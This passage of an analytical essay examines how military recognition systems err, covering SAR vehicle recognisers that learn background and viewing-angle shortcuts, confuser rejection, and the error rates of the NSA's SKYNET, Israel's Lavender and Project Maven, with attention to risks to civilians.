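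As with the photographs, high accuracy from the background alone shows that the ground predicts the vehicle's type, but not that a network uses the ground when the vehicle is visible. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the scene.

### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR has an official test in which networks train on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and then classify vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. ConvNeXt correctly classified 96.8 per cent of fresh images from the training scenes but 22.8 per cent of images from the new scenes. The background-only network's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 6.9 per cent, so what it had learned about the ground hardly helped in the new scenes.

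Hiding the surroundings raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, with gains of about eight points in the factory and urban scenes and four in woodland. If the network had ignored unfamiliar ground, hiding it would have made no difference. The improvement is good evidence that the network trained on full images used the background and was misled by it.

But an accuracy of 30.8 per cent is still very low. The vehicle-only network had scored 94.7 per cent in the training scenes, so it lost 64 points even with most of the background hidden. Some ground was still visible, because the typical vehicle's bounding box fills only about a third of the square. Trees and walls can also hide part of a vehicle or bounce extra echoes off it, which changes the image of the vehicle itself. The background shortcut explains only part of why accuracy falls so far in a new place.

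With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 5.9 points more accurate than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on familiar ATRNet-STAR scenes, which suggests that it relied more on the background. Shaya had reason to hope for the opposite, because pretraining on radar images might have taught the model to focus on the vehicle. The two models were almost equally accurate on full images, so ordinary test scores would not have shown the difference. SARATR-X was also more accurate in the new scenes when given only the vehicle, at 26.1 per cent against 16.8 for ConvNeXt.

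This means that SARATR-X is better at identifying the vehicle type from the ground alone. It is weaker evidence that the model depends more on the ground when the vehicle is in the image. Shaya suggests, but didn't test, that the model may have learned terrain especially well because it was trained to fill in hidden patches of radar images, which are mostly terrain.

The ranking of the two models in the new scenes is not reliable. ConvNeXt did better than SARATR-X in this study but worse in the official results, where it scored 16.5 per cent and SARATR-X scored 19.5. Both models did badly in both sets of results.

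### Gaps in the reference library

Operators of a radar recogniser normally know the angle from which the radar took an image, but they may not have examples of every vehicle from that angle. A recogniser's reference library is the set of vehicles and viewing conditions it trained on. Shaya tested how gaps in this library affect the recogniser's answers.

The first experiment used the same number of training images for every ATRNet-STAR vehicle but varied the depression angles. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. With the total number of images fixed, spreading them over more angles didn't help. A network trained only at 30 degrees got 71.0 per cent right at 45, while one trained at both 15 and 30 got 63.9 because it had fewer images from 30 degrees, the closer angle. The result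 might be different with more data at every angle.

In the second experiment, the library had training images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types at two angles, and of the other ten at only the first. The network then classified vehicles at the second angle. Shaya ran the experiment four times with a different ten each time, so that every type lacked the second angle once.

| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten incomplete types | Accuracy on the thirty complete types | Incomplete types given the name of a complete one |
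|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Completing the library for most vehicles made recognition worse for the rest. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the ten incomplete types fell from 22.4 per cent to 9.0. The network labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the thirty complete types, compared with 75 per cent if it had chosen at random among all 40. It labelled only about 1.5 per cent as another incomplete type, so 98 per cent of its errors on these vehicles named a complete type.

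Shaya's explanation is that the angle itself became a clue. During training, every image from the second angle belonged to one of the thirty complete types, so an image that merely looked as if it came from that angle probably belonged to one of them too. The camera angle played the same role as the weather in the tank legend. A user who checked the system on the complete types would see it perform fairly well and might not suspect a problem.

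Shaya calls the wrong answers confident identifications, but the experiment counted only the names given, not their confidence scores. A wrong name with a low score would be much less dangerous than one with a high score.

The result suggests a specific danger for civilians, though this is an inference, since every vehicle in the experiment was civilian. Suppose an army has deliberately collected radar images of tanks and launchers from many angles, but has images of farm trucks from only one. A recogniser trained on these images could learn to associate the other angles with military vehicles. It might then label a farm truck as a launcher mainly because the aircraft was flying lower than usual. If the image library contains no farm trucks and the recogniser cannot answer "unknown", it has to give the truck a military label.

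### A doubtful test of shifted vehicles

Another study, *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026), reports that a network scored 93 per cent on MSTAR but 41 per cent on ATRNet-STAR images in which the vehicles were off-centre and rotated. This appears to show that small changes can sharply reduce an MSTAR network's accuracy. MSTAR vehicles always sit near the middle of the image, so a network might well depend on that.

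The comparison is hard to trust. The results for ATRNet-STAR list ten military vehicles, such as the T-72 and the BMP-2, but the published collection contains only civilian ones. Milligan also attributes the collection to an American report of 2020, but the collection of that name is Chinese and dates from 2025. The MSTAR results cover seven classes, which do not include four of the ten vehicles in the second test. This is odd if the same trained network was used in both tests. The images in the second test may have been altered MSTAR pictures or something else. Milligan describes the paper as work in progress, and until it is clearer which images it used, the fall to 41 per cent is not usable evidence about either collection.

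### Confuser vehicles

Radar engineers call a vehicle that a recogniser might mistake for a target a "confuser", and they have worried about confusers for decades. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, 1993) described a system with three stages. The first picked out bright spots, the second discarded natural objects, and the third discarded man-made objects that weren't targets, then sorted the rest into tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers. Later tests, such as those in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004), measured how well a classifier could both name targets and reject confusers.

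Many learned recognisers lost the ability to label a target "unknown" because their builders trained and tested them on the same fixed list of types. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, argue that such systems are not robust to types missing from their training data, and propose one that can label those types "unknown".

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory, divided vehicles into three groups. Ten types were targets that the network had to identify. Three were known confusers, which appeared in training with the label "unknown". The rest were new confusers, which appeared only in the test.

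Just before it names a vehicle, the network reduces the image to 128 numbers. The researchers took the square root of the sum of their squares, which they call the feature magnitude. Training pushed this magnitude towards zero for the known confusers and above 50 for the targets. In the test, the network answered "unknown" whenever the magnitude fell below a threshold. The researchers hoped that vehicles unlike any the network had seen would also produce a small magnitude.

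Flynn and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen target has a larger magnitude than a randomly chosen confuser. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A single network trained on simulated images and 250 real ones scored 0.912, and averaging 25 such networks raised the score to 0.952. Without any real images, a single network scored 0.823 and the average of 25 scored 0.797, so averaging helped only when the training data included real images.

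A recogniser with a score of 0.952 could still raise many false alarms in use. If the magnitudes of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a balanced threshold would get about 12 per cent of each group wrong. On a road with 1,000 confusers and ten targets, the recogniser would accept about 120 confusers and nine targets. In the actual test, the combined networks named 92 per cent of the targets correctly when they didn't have to reject anything, but only 74 per cent of all vehicles correctly when they did. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to confusers that passed the threshold, which the networks mistook for two particular types of target. In the partial-library experiment, too, unknown vehicles that passed the threshold were given the names of known ones.

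These confusers came from the same military collections as the targets, which is common practice. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained on seven of the MSTAR types, including the truck and the bulldozer, and kept the other three, a tank and two armoured troop carriers, as unknowns. The danger to civilians arises in the opposite case, when the library contains armoured vehicles but not trucks.

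Radar images of civilian vehicles exist. Besides ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues list CV Domes, a simulated set covering ten civilian types, and Gotcha, which was recorded from an aircraft. *Deep Learning Based Advanced SAR Automatic Target Recognition Algorithms*, a lecture summary from the engineering society IEEE AESS, describes work on unfamiliar vehicles that used both CV Domes and a set of images of military vehicles. It mentions 95 per cent accuracy in recognising targets after training on simulated images, but not how often civilian vehicles were mistaken for military ones.

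*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested programs on new non-radar images of military relevance and grouped cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class. This was sensible because the programs had learned from civilian data and had no category for tanks, but it meant that mistaking a bus for a tank couldn't count as an error.

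None of these experiments measured how often a recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, let alone how often it would judge one hostile. Combining the existing collections wouldn't be enough to measure this. MSTAR shows military vehicles on American grass at a resolution of 0.3 metres, and ATRNet-STAR shows civilian vehicles in Chinese scenes at 0.12 to 0.15 metres. A network trained on both could separate the two groups perfectly by image sharpness, much as the X-ray networks learned to recognise hospitals. A fair test would need images of civilian and military vehicles in the same fields, taken by the same radar from the same angles.

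## Systems that score people as suspected fighters

Nobody can check a suspected fighter's status just by looking, as they could with the vehicles in the radar experiments. Armed forces also keep the systems that score people secret, so the public knows about them mainly from leaked documents and from officers who have talked to journalists. Two systems are relatively well documented: SKYNET, an American program that searched phone records in Pakistan, and Lavender, which the Israeli army has reportedly used in Gaza.

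### Looking for couriers in phone records

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an experiment at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Analysts had the phone identifiers of a few couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways.

They worked from metadata, which records who called whom, when and from where, but not what anyone said. The search covered about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Identifiers don't match people one to one, since a trader may carry two phones and a family may share one.

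The analysts calculated 80 features for each phone, covering its owner's routine, contacts and travel. The couriers' phones had connected to more cell towers than typical phones, which meant that the couriers travelled more than most people, as lorry drivers and travelling salesmen also do.

A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviour the agency considered suspicious, including regular trips between particular cities, overnight stays, visits to airports, swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off often, and receiving calls without making any. Each has ordinary explanations. For example, someone who has run out of credit can still receive calls, and someone whose village has frequent power cuts may switch the phone off to save the battery. The courier detector is a separate item on this list, so the handset habits may not all have been among its 80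 features.

### A forest grown from seven couriers

The analysts first tried a simple detector that averaged the known couriers' features and scored each phone by how close it came to that average. Early tests looked promising, but the detector did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. It then had to flag 20 per cent of the other phones to catch half the couriers, whereas random flagging would have had to flag 50 per cent. Part of the early success probably came from comparing the couriers with phones that were easy to tell apart from theirs.

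A random forest did far better. It combines many decision trees, each of which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether a phone connected to more than 40 towers in a month and, if it did, the next might be whether it made fewer than three calls a day. The training algorithm selects the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else. A single tree easily fits coincidences in its training examples, so the algorithm trains each tree on a different random sample and considers only a few randomly chosen features for each question. The score is the share of trees that classify the phone's user as a courier.

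Averaging the trees' votes removes many chance errors that affect only some trees, but it doesn't help with a peculiarity that all the known couriers share, because nearly every tree will learn it.

The NSA had only seven courier phones to learn from. The analysts trained the forest on six and tested whether it could find the seventh, then repeated this until they had left out each phone once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. This was fairly safe, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include only about two of them.

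The table gives the main results from the slides. The false-positive rates are for the threshold at which the detector misses half the couriers. The last two columns show how many of the highest-scoring phones, out of all 55 million scored, the NSA was already watching.

| Method | False-positive rate | Already watched, top 500 | Already watched, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
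| Forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Forest with added training phones | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The analysts found the added phones by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier". According to NSA slides, they then kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns. Travel therefore helped determine which phones were used as examples of couriers, and the forest learned how couriers travel from those examples. The earlier example of the analyst who distrusted night drivers has the same problem, because night movement influenced the label "hostile".

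On a test set of 100,000 phones, rates of 0.18 and 0.008 per cent correspond to 180 and eight false alarms. With as few as eight, the true rate could easily be half or twice the measured one. The threshold was even less certain, because missing half of seven couriers means missing three or four, and one courier with different habits could have moved the threshold and changed the false-positive rate. On another measure in the slides, based on how close to the very top the left-out couriers ranked, the added training phones made the forest slightly worse.

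### From a rate to a number of phones

Across 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent gives about 99,000 false alarms, and the lower rate of 0.008 per cent gives about 4,400.

Several press accounts mixed these figures up. SiliconANGLE (2016) paired the lower rate with "up to 99,000 people". In the Ars Technica article *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) correctly matched 99,000 with the higher rate, but then got 15,000 by applying the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million, many of whom had no phone in the data. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist* paired the higher rate with the right number.

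Even 4,400 false alarms would far outnumber the correct detections if couriers were rare. Suppose 100 of the phones belonged to couriers. The better forest would find 50 of them and flag 4,400 other phones, so only about 1 per cent of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers. For the forest trained only on the known couriers, the share would be about 0.05 per cent.

These totals assume that the NSA would act on every phone above the threshold. The agency could instead look only at the highest scores, and the analysts did examine the top 500. They found that 21 of those phones were already under surveillance and took this as a sign that they were on the right track. That is reasonable evidence that the scores weren't random, since 500 phones chosen by chance would have included fewer than one on average. But the NSA watches people it suspects, and its suspicions can be wrong. The other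 479 phones might have belonged to unknown couriers or to civilians who travelled a lot.

George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, told Ars Technica that a detector produces fewer false alarms in a group where real targets are more common, such as people within two calls of a suspect. He linked this to a line in the results table that reads "+ Anchory Selectors". That line refers to the phones added for training, but his general point is right, and the second set of slides describes a search for travellers who were one or two calls from a suspect. Such a search would still include suspects' relatives and the people who interview them.

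### The journalist who travelled like a courier

According to one slide, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Grothoff and Porup call him the program's highest-rated target overall, but the slide's ranking covers only people who had visited both cities.

Zaidan reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The Intercept recounts that he interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received a number of his taped messages. Such a reporter, like a courier, has to travel where al-Qaeda's members are and keep in touch with people who can reach them. In a narrow sense the detector had worked, because it found a phone with travel and contact patterns like a courier's.

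The slide, however, calls Zaidan a "member of al-Qa'ida" and of the Muslim Brotherhood. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group and said interviewing key people in the region was a normal part of his job. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who also interviewed bin Laden, said any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect by that standard.

The accusation may not have come from SKYNET. The slide includes Zaidan's number on a US terrorism watch list, which suggests that the government already had a file on him, so his case is weaker evidence that the program turned an unsuspected journalist into a suspect. The case doesn't count as a success for the program either, because the slides contain no evidence for the listing and the government gave none. If officials had listed him because of his travel and contacts, the score would be based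 on the same information and wouldn't independently support the listing.

### Patrick Ball's criticism and the reply

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who leads research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that the NSA had too few known terrorists to train or test a model properly. He told Ars Technica that if the agency had tested the model on the records it used for training, its assessment of the model was "completely bullshit".

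The analysts tested the forest on each courier after leaving that courier out of the training data. For the 100,000 ordinary phones, the slides don't make clear whether the analysts measured false alarms on the same phones they had used to train the forest. If they did, the forest had been trained to give those phones low scores, and its false-positive rate on the remaining 55 million would be higher.

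Grothoff and Porup also point out that the seven couriers came from a known cluster, while the comparison phones belonged mostly to strangers. Leaving out one courier therefore tests whether the forest can find another member of the same cluster. The forest may still miss a courier who serves a different leader on different roads, and flag a bus driver who works the first cluster's route. When the NSA's analysts grouped phones by similarity across all 80 features, the al-Qaeda phones mostly stayed together. Couriers in general may be alike, or these ones may have worked together, and seven phones are too few to tell which.

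Unrelated people share some habits by chance. If each of the 80 features divided the population in half, six people chosen at random would, on average, all fall on the same side of two or three of them. A forest trained on six couriers could treat those coincidences as signs of being a courier, although the random comparison phones would provide evidence against this, since each habit is also common among other people.

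Ball's criticism was milder in his correspondence with SC Magazine. He called random forests a good method but thought the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the testing inadequate. This criticism fits the slides better than the claim that the NSA tested on its training data.

Defenders of the program have a good reply to the headline about thousands of deaths. The last slide lists the results as preliminary, with much work remaining. The second set of slides includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports. An agency looking for couriers also has a reason to keep them alive, since a courier can lead it to his employer. The Intercept notes that the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one.

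No public document shows that anyone ordered a strike because of a SKYNET score alone, and Grothoff and Porup concede they don't know what happened to the people it flagged. But metadata did contribute to strikes. The Intercept reports that other leaked documents describe drone targets whom the government identified partly from phone records. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

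### Lavender

The allegations about Lavender connect a score to air strikes much more directly. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They said Lavender used surveillance data to rate almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

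The program learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for them in everyone else. Journalists usually illustrate those characteristics with examples from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. In his examples, a person's rating rises if he belongs to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changes phones every few months or often changes address.

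War can make the last two habits almost universal. One of +972's sources said Palestinians change phones all the time during a war, and Human Rights Watch reported in September 2024 that the fighting had displaced virtually everyone in Gaza. If a program had learned from peacetime records that militants move house more often than other people, it would have raised the ratings of families fleeing the bombing. The harvest traffic in the invented district caused false alarms in the same way. But nobody has published Lavender's real features or shown whether the army retrained it during the war, so this failure is plausible but unproven.

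The officers said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of operatives. In a territory that Hamas governed, a policeman or rescue worker might call many of the same people as a fighter would.

The program also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used an operative's old phone. In these cases, it had attached evidence to the wrong person. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. If he is right, removing every spurious correlation from the training data would not fix the largest source of error.

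A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. As he saw it, this made the program more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication. If he was right, these errors came from the labels in the training data rather than from the program's failure to learn them.

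### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Human Rights Watch (2024) provides the most specific public information about the learning method. It examined a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another program built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning.

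An ordinary detector learns from examples of both categories, in this case fighters and civilians. An army may have a list of people it believes are fighters, but no list of confirmed civilians. Its records on everyone else cover mostly civilians, but also some fighters it hasn't identified. A program that treated all of these people as civilians would learn to give the unidentified fighters low scores. That hardly mattered for SKYNET, because the couriers it was looking for were extremely rare, but it would matter more in a territory with tens of thousands of fighters.

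One standard solution starts by training a detector to predict who is *on the list*. Let x be a person's features, s = 1 mean that the person is on the list, and y = 1 mean that the person is a fighter. If the list contains only fighters, and every fighter has the same chance c of being on it, then

P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x).

Dividing by c turns the probability of being on the list into the probability of being a fighter. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 2,000 fighters and the army has 500 of them on its list, so c is 0.25. If 5 per cent of the people with a certain profile are on the list, the method estimates that 20 per cent of them are fighters.

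It is a strong assumption that every fighter is equally likely to be identified, because armies are more likely to identify fighters who are easier to watch. For example, 1,000 people might use a messaging app that the army can intercept and another 1,000 might not, with 100 fighters in each group. If the army has identified 50 of the fighters who use the app and five of the others, it knows 55 of the 200, so the builder sets c at 0.275. Fighters make up 10 per cent of both groups, but the method estimates 18 per cent for app users and 2 per cent for non-users, so using the app becomes an indicator only because the army can read the messages.

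The method also fails if civilians are on the list. Suppose 500 civil defence workers have a distinctive pattern of calls, because they work in shifts and answer emergencies, and the army has put 100 of them on its list of fighters. One in five people with this pattern is then on the list. With c at 0.25, the method gives each of the 500 an 80 per cent chance of being a fighter, even if none of them is. The loose definition that +972's source described could have spread in this way from a few hundred records to the whole profession.

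The army also has to estimate c, because it doesn't know how many fighters it has failed to identify. A builder can do this by averaging the detector's scores for known fighters who weren't in its training data. This works if no civilians share those fighters' profiles. But if half the people with the same profiles are civilians, the estimate of c will be half its true value, and people with a 50 per cent chance of being fighters will get a score of 100 per cent.

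An error in c doesn't change the order in which the program ranks people, because it multiplies every score by the same amount. An army that attacked a fixed number of people from the top of the ranking would choose the same ones, and would only be wrong about how certain it should be. Uneven surveillance and civilians on the list do change the order.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the method is inadequate for deciding who is a lawful target and relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This goes a little too far as a criticism of the mathematics, because the method can give good probabilities when its assumptions hold. It is more persuasive as a criticism of the method's use in Gaza, where the army would have had to identify fighters evenly across the population despite watching some people more closely than others. No public document explains which version of the method the army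 used or how it tested those assumptions.

### What the 10 per cent error rate measured

The officers told +972 that Lavender misidentified people as affiliated with Hamas in about 10 per cent of cases. The figure came from an internal check around two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. According to the sources, the army then approved widespread use of Lavender's lists.

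This is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, not the false-positive rate that the NSA reported. If it held for all 37,000 people marked at the peak, about 3,700 had no affiliation. That would be a false-positive rate of roughly 0.16 per cent among Gaza's other residents, close to the 0.18 per cent for SKYNET's first random forest. Yet nine in ten of Lavender's flags would be right, while nearly all of SKYNET's would be wrong in the example with 100 couriers. The difference comes from how common the targets are, as Bayes' rule implies.

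A random sample of flagged people is a sensible way to estimate this error, and several hundred are enough to keep the effect of chance small. With 300 people, the margin would be three to four percentage points either way. The meaning of "affiliation" is a bigger worry. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, and if the reviewers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. If 20 per cent of the people flagged were such workers, the check would still show 90 per cent accuracy, but only 70 per cent of those flagged would be fighters.

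The reviewers may also have relied on the same intelligence that produced the rating. If a man's file linked him to an operative's old phone, a reviewer who checked only the file could easily have confirmed the mistake.

The figure would not have stayed at 10 per cent either. B. said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. B. also said that when the army defined operatives more broadly, the program began to produce "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". A lower threshold normally adds people on weaker evidence, so a larger share of them will be civilians.

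The Israeli army rejects much of this account. It told +972 that it doesn't use AI to incriminate people, that its programs are "auxiliary tools", and that an analyst must independently verify every target. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes an army statement about a database that cross-references intelligence, which the army said "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The article also cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who likewise describe such tools as only a preliminary part of the process.

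These statements contradict the officers most directly on how people used the ratings. Some officers said they checked only whether a target was male, which took about 20 seconds. An army can require independent analysis in its written rules while officers skip it in practice. The statements conflict less with the officers' accounts on whether a program produced ratings, because a database can contain scores that a program has learned.

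### Errors that came from the words

An Associated Press investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), found errors that could arise before any program scored a person. The Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation of Arabic into Hebrew. The army says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations.

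An officer also told the Associated Press that a targeting system had misidentified a list of high-school students as potential fighters. The system had attached a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" to several people's profiles. The spreadsheet contained at least 1,000 names from an exam list, and he said it was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles. The mistake seems to have come from misreading a document, so it isn't clear evidence of a learned shortcut. But if records like these enter the training data as signs of membership, a detector could learn to treat ordinary school documents as suspicious.

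Mednick and colleagues drew on interviews and on internal company data, which showed that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the October 2023 attack. The data confirm heavy use of commercial AI but do not show how often it contributed to a mistaken strike. The army said that AI produced more targets "but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped it reduce civilian casualties. Fortune reported that Microsoft said in May 2025 it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza.

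### Why insiders can't supply an error rate

Insiders can be good witnesses to a system's design. The NSA's analysts wrote their slides for colleagues, who needed to know which data the analysts had used and how they had tested the detector. In Lavender's case, the commander's book, the Unit 8200 presentation and the anonymous officers all describe programs that compare people with known militants. The book and the presentation promote this technology, while several of the officers criticise it, so their agreement is hard to dismiss as one side's propaganda. The claim that the training data included civil defence workers is less well supported because it comes from a single source.

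To measure a system's error rate, an investigator would have to know who was flagged at a particular threshold on a particular date, draw a random sample of them, and establish each person's status without relying on the intelligence behind the score. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of civilians the system had scored. The test in the NSA's slides was run by the system's builders and included only seven couriers. The officers' figure of 10 per cent is a secondhand account of a check whose records nobody outside the army has seen.

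Officers' memories of mistakes can't fill this gap. Officers can report only the mistakes that someone noticed, such as the exam list. If a strike kills a man carrying his brother's phone, the army may record him as the brother and never count an error. But officers troubled by what they saw may be more willing to talk to journalists, which would make mistakes seem more common than they were. The testimony doesn't show which effect is larger.

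A list of civilians killed in strikes wouldn't show whom the tools had scored wrongly, since many died because they were near the target. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence, so outsiders can't tell which deaths followed from a wrong score. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, says nobody can fully verify the reporting as a whole without access to the army's systems.

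Even full access to the army's files might not provide the number. Sylvia (2025) lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's targeting programs. If nobody went back to find out who the dead were, the files would contain the scores and the strikes but not the information needed to check them.

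## Military image recognition in tests and in the field

Programs that label tanks or trucks in aerial pictures are easier to test than programs that score people. A few test results have become public, mostly through officials' remarks and journalists' reports. These accounts seldom include the images or the number of false alarms, so it is often hard to tell what went wrong.

### A missile seen from a new angle

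In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a trial of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when it searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. When it searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence.

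A user who trusted those scores would have expected ten wrong answers in every hundred but got 75. Raising the threshold would probably not have helped much, because an average score of 90 per cent means that the wrong answers averaged at least 87 per cent, even if every right answer scored 100. Shaya's radar experiments did not establish how confident a recogniser is in its wrong answers, and this trial suggests that its confidence can stay high. Training raises the score for the correct label on the training images, but nothing in the basic procedure lowers the scores for images unlike them.

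Simpson blamed the Air Force, saying "we fed it the wrong training data". The program may have learned a shortcut, such as the look of the ground at one test site, but the trial doesn't establish that. An upright missile looks long and thin from the side but almost like a disc from above, so a program that had correctly learned the long shape could also fail. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, and Shaya found that a change of angle alone can sharply reduce accuracy. The trial is good evidence of overconfidence after a distribution shift, but a spurious correlation is only one of several possible causes.

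It is also unclear from Simpson's remarks what kind of errors the program made. If it overlooked missiles, those errors didn't directly endanger civilians. If it reported missiles that weren't there, it may have mistaken something like a fuel lorry for a launcher.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that image recognition systems become brittle when their training data contains too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Armed forces can't always fill these gaps. They may have plenty of overhead video but few pictures from other angles, and they can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles whenever they like, so developers increasingly add artificial images. A shortage of images is harder to justify for buses and farm trucks, which anyone can photograph from any angle.

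### A walker and a tree

In a video from October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm and boasted that it could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. The incident appears in *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article on a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report about data problems.

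A company chooses the clips for its own presentation, so people who had good reason to look for the mistake probably missed it. But one clip isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and nobody has explained the cause. The algorithm may have relied on a shortcut, such as an upright shape or contrast with the asphalt, which a person and a tree can share. It may also have had no separate category for people and drawn the same box around anything that wasn't a vehicle.

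Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the UNIDIR report, was more worried about failures that testing never reveals. Soldiers who know that a camera confuses trees with people can watch for that mistake. But if nobody has tested an infrared sensor near hot radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt it when it registers a cluster of them as people. Holland Michel also described a drone that wrongly reports very few civilians in an area. This error would endanger civilians without labelling any of them hostile.

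### Where Maven's 60 per cent comes from

The best-known military image recogniser belongs to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem where no lives were at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

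Maven now has a much more direct role in attacks. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and radars to identify potential targets. The Pentagon made it a long-term "program of record" in March 2026, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Its accuracy therefore matters much more than it did in 2017, but few accuracy figures are public, and those are old.

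In 2026 Military Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, wrote that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. According to a summary of Bloomberg's findings on the news platform Nordot, soldiers could correctly identify a *tank* 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The figures in Military Times therefore appear to apply to tanks rather than to objects in general, and they were two years old when the article presented them as current.

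A week after combat trials began in December 2017, Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites Katrina Manson's finding, in her book *Project Maven* (2026), that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent.

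These numbers describe different tasks, so they don't form a trend. Telling a person from a building is much easier than recognising a tank. The contrast between 80 per cent early in the trials and less than 30 per cent in new terrain resembles what Beery and colleagues found when they moved an animal recogniser to new sites. In both cases, though, more than the location may have changed.

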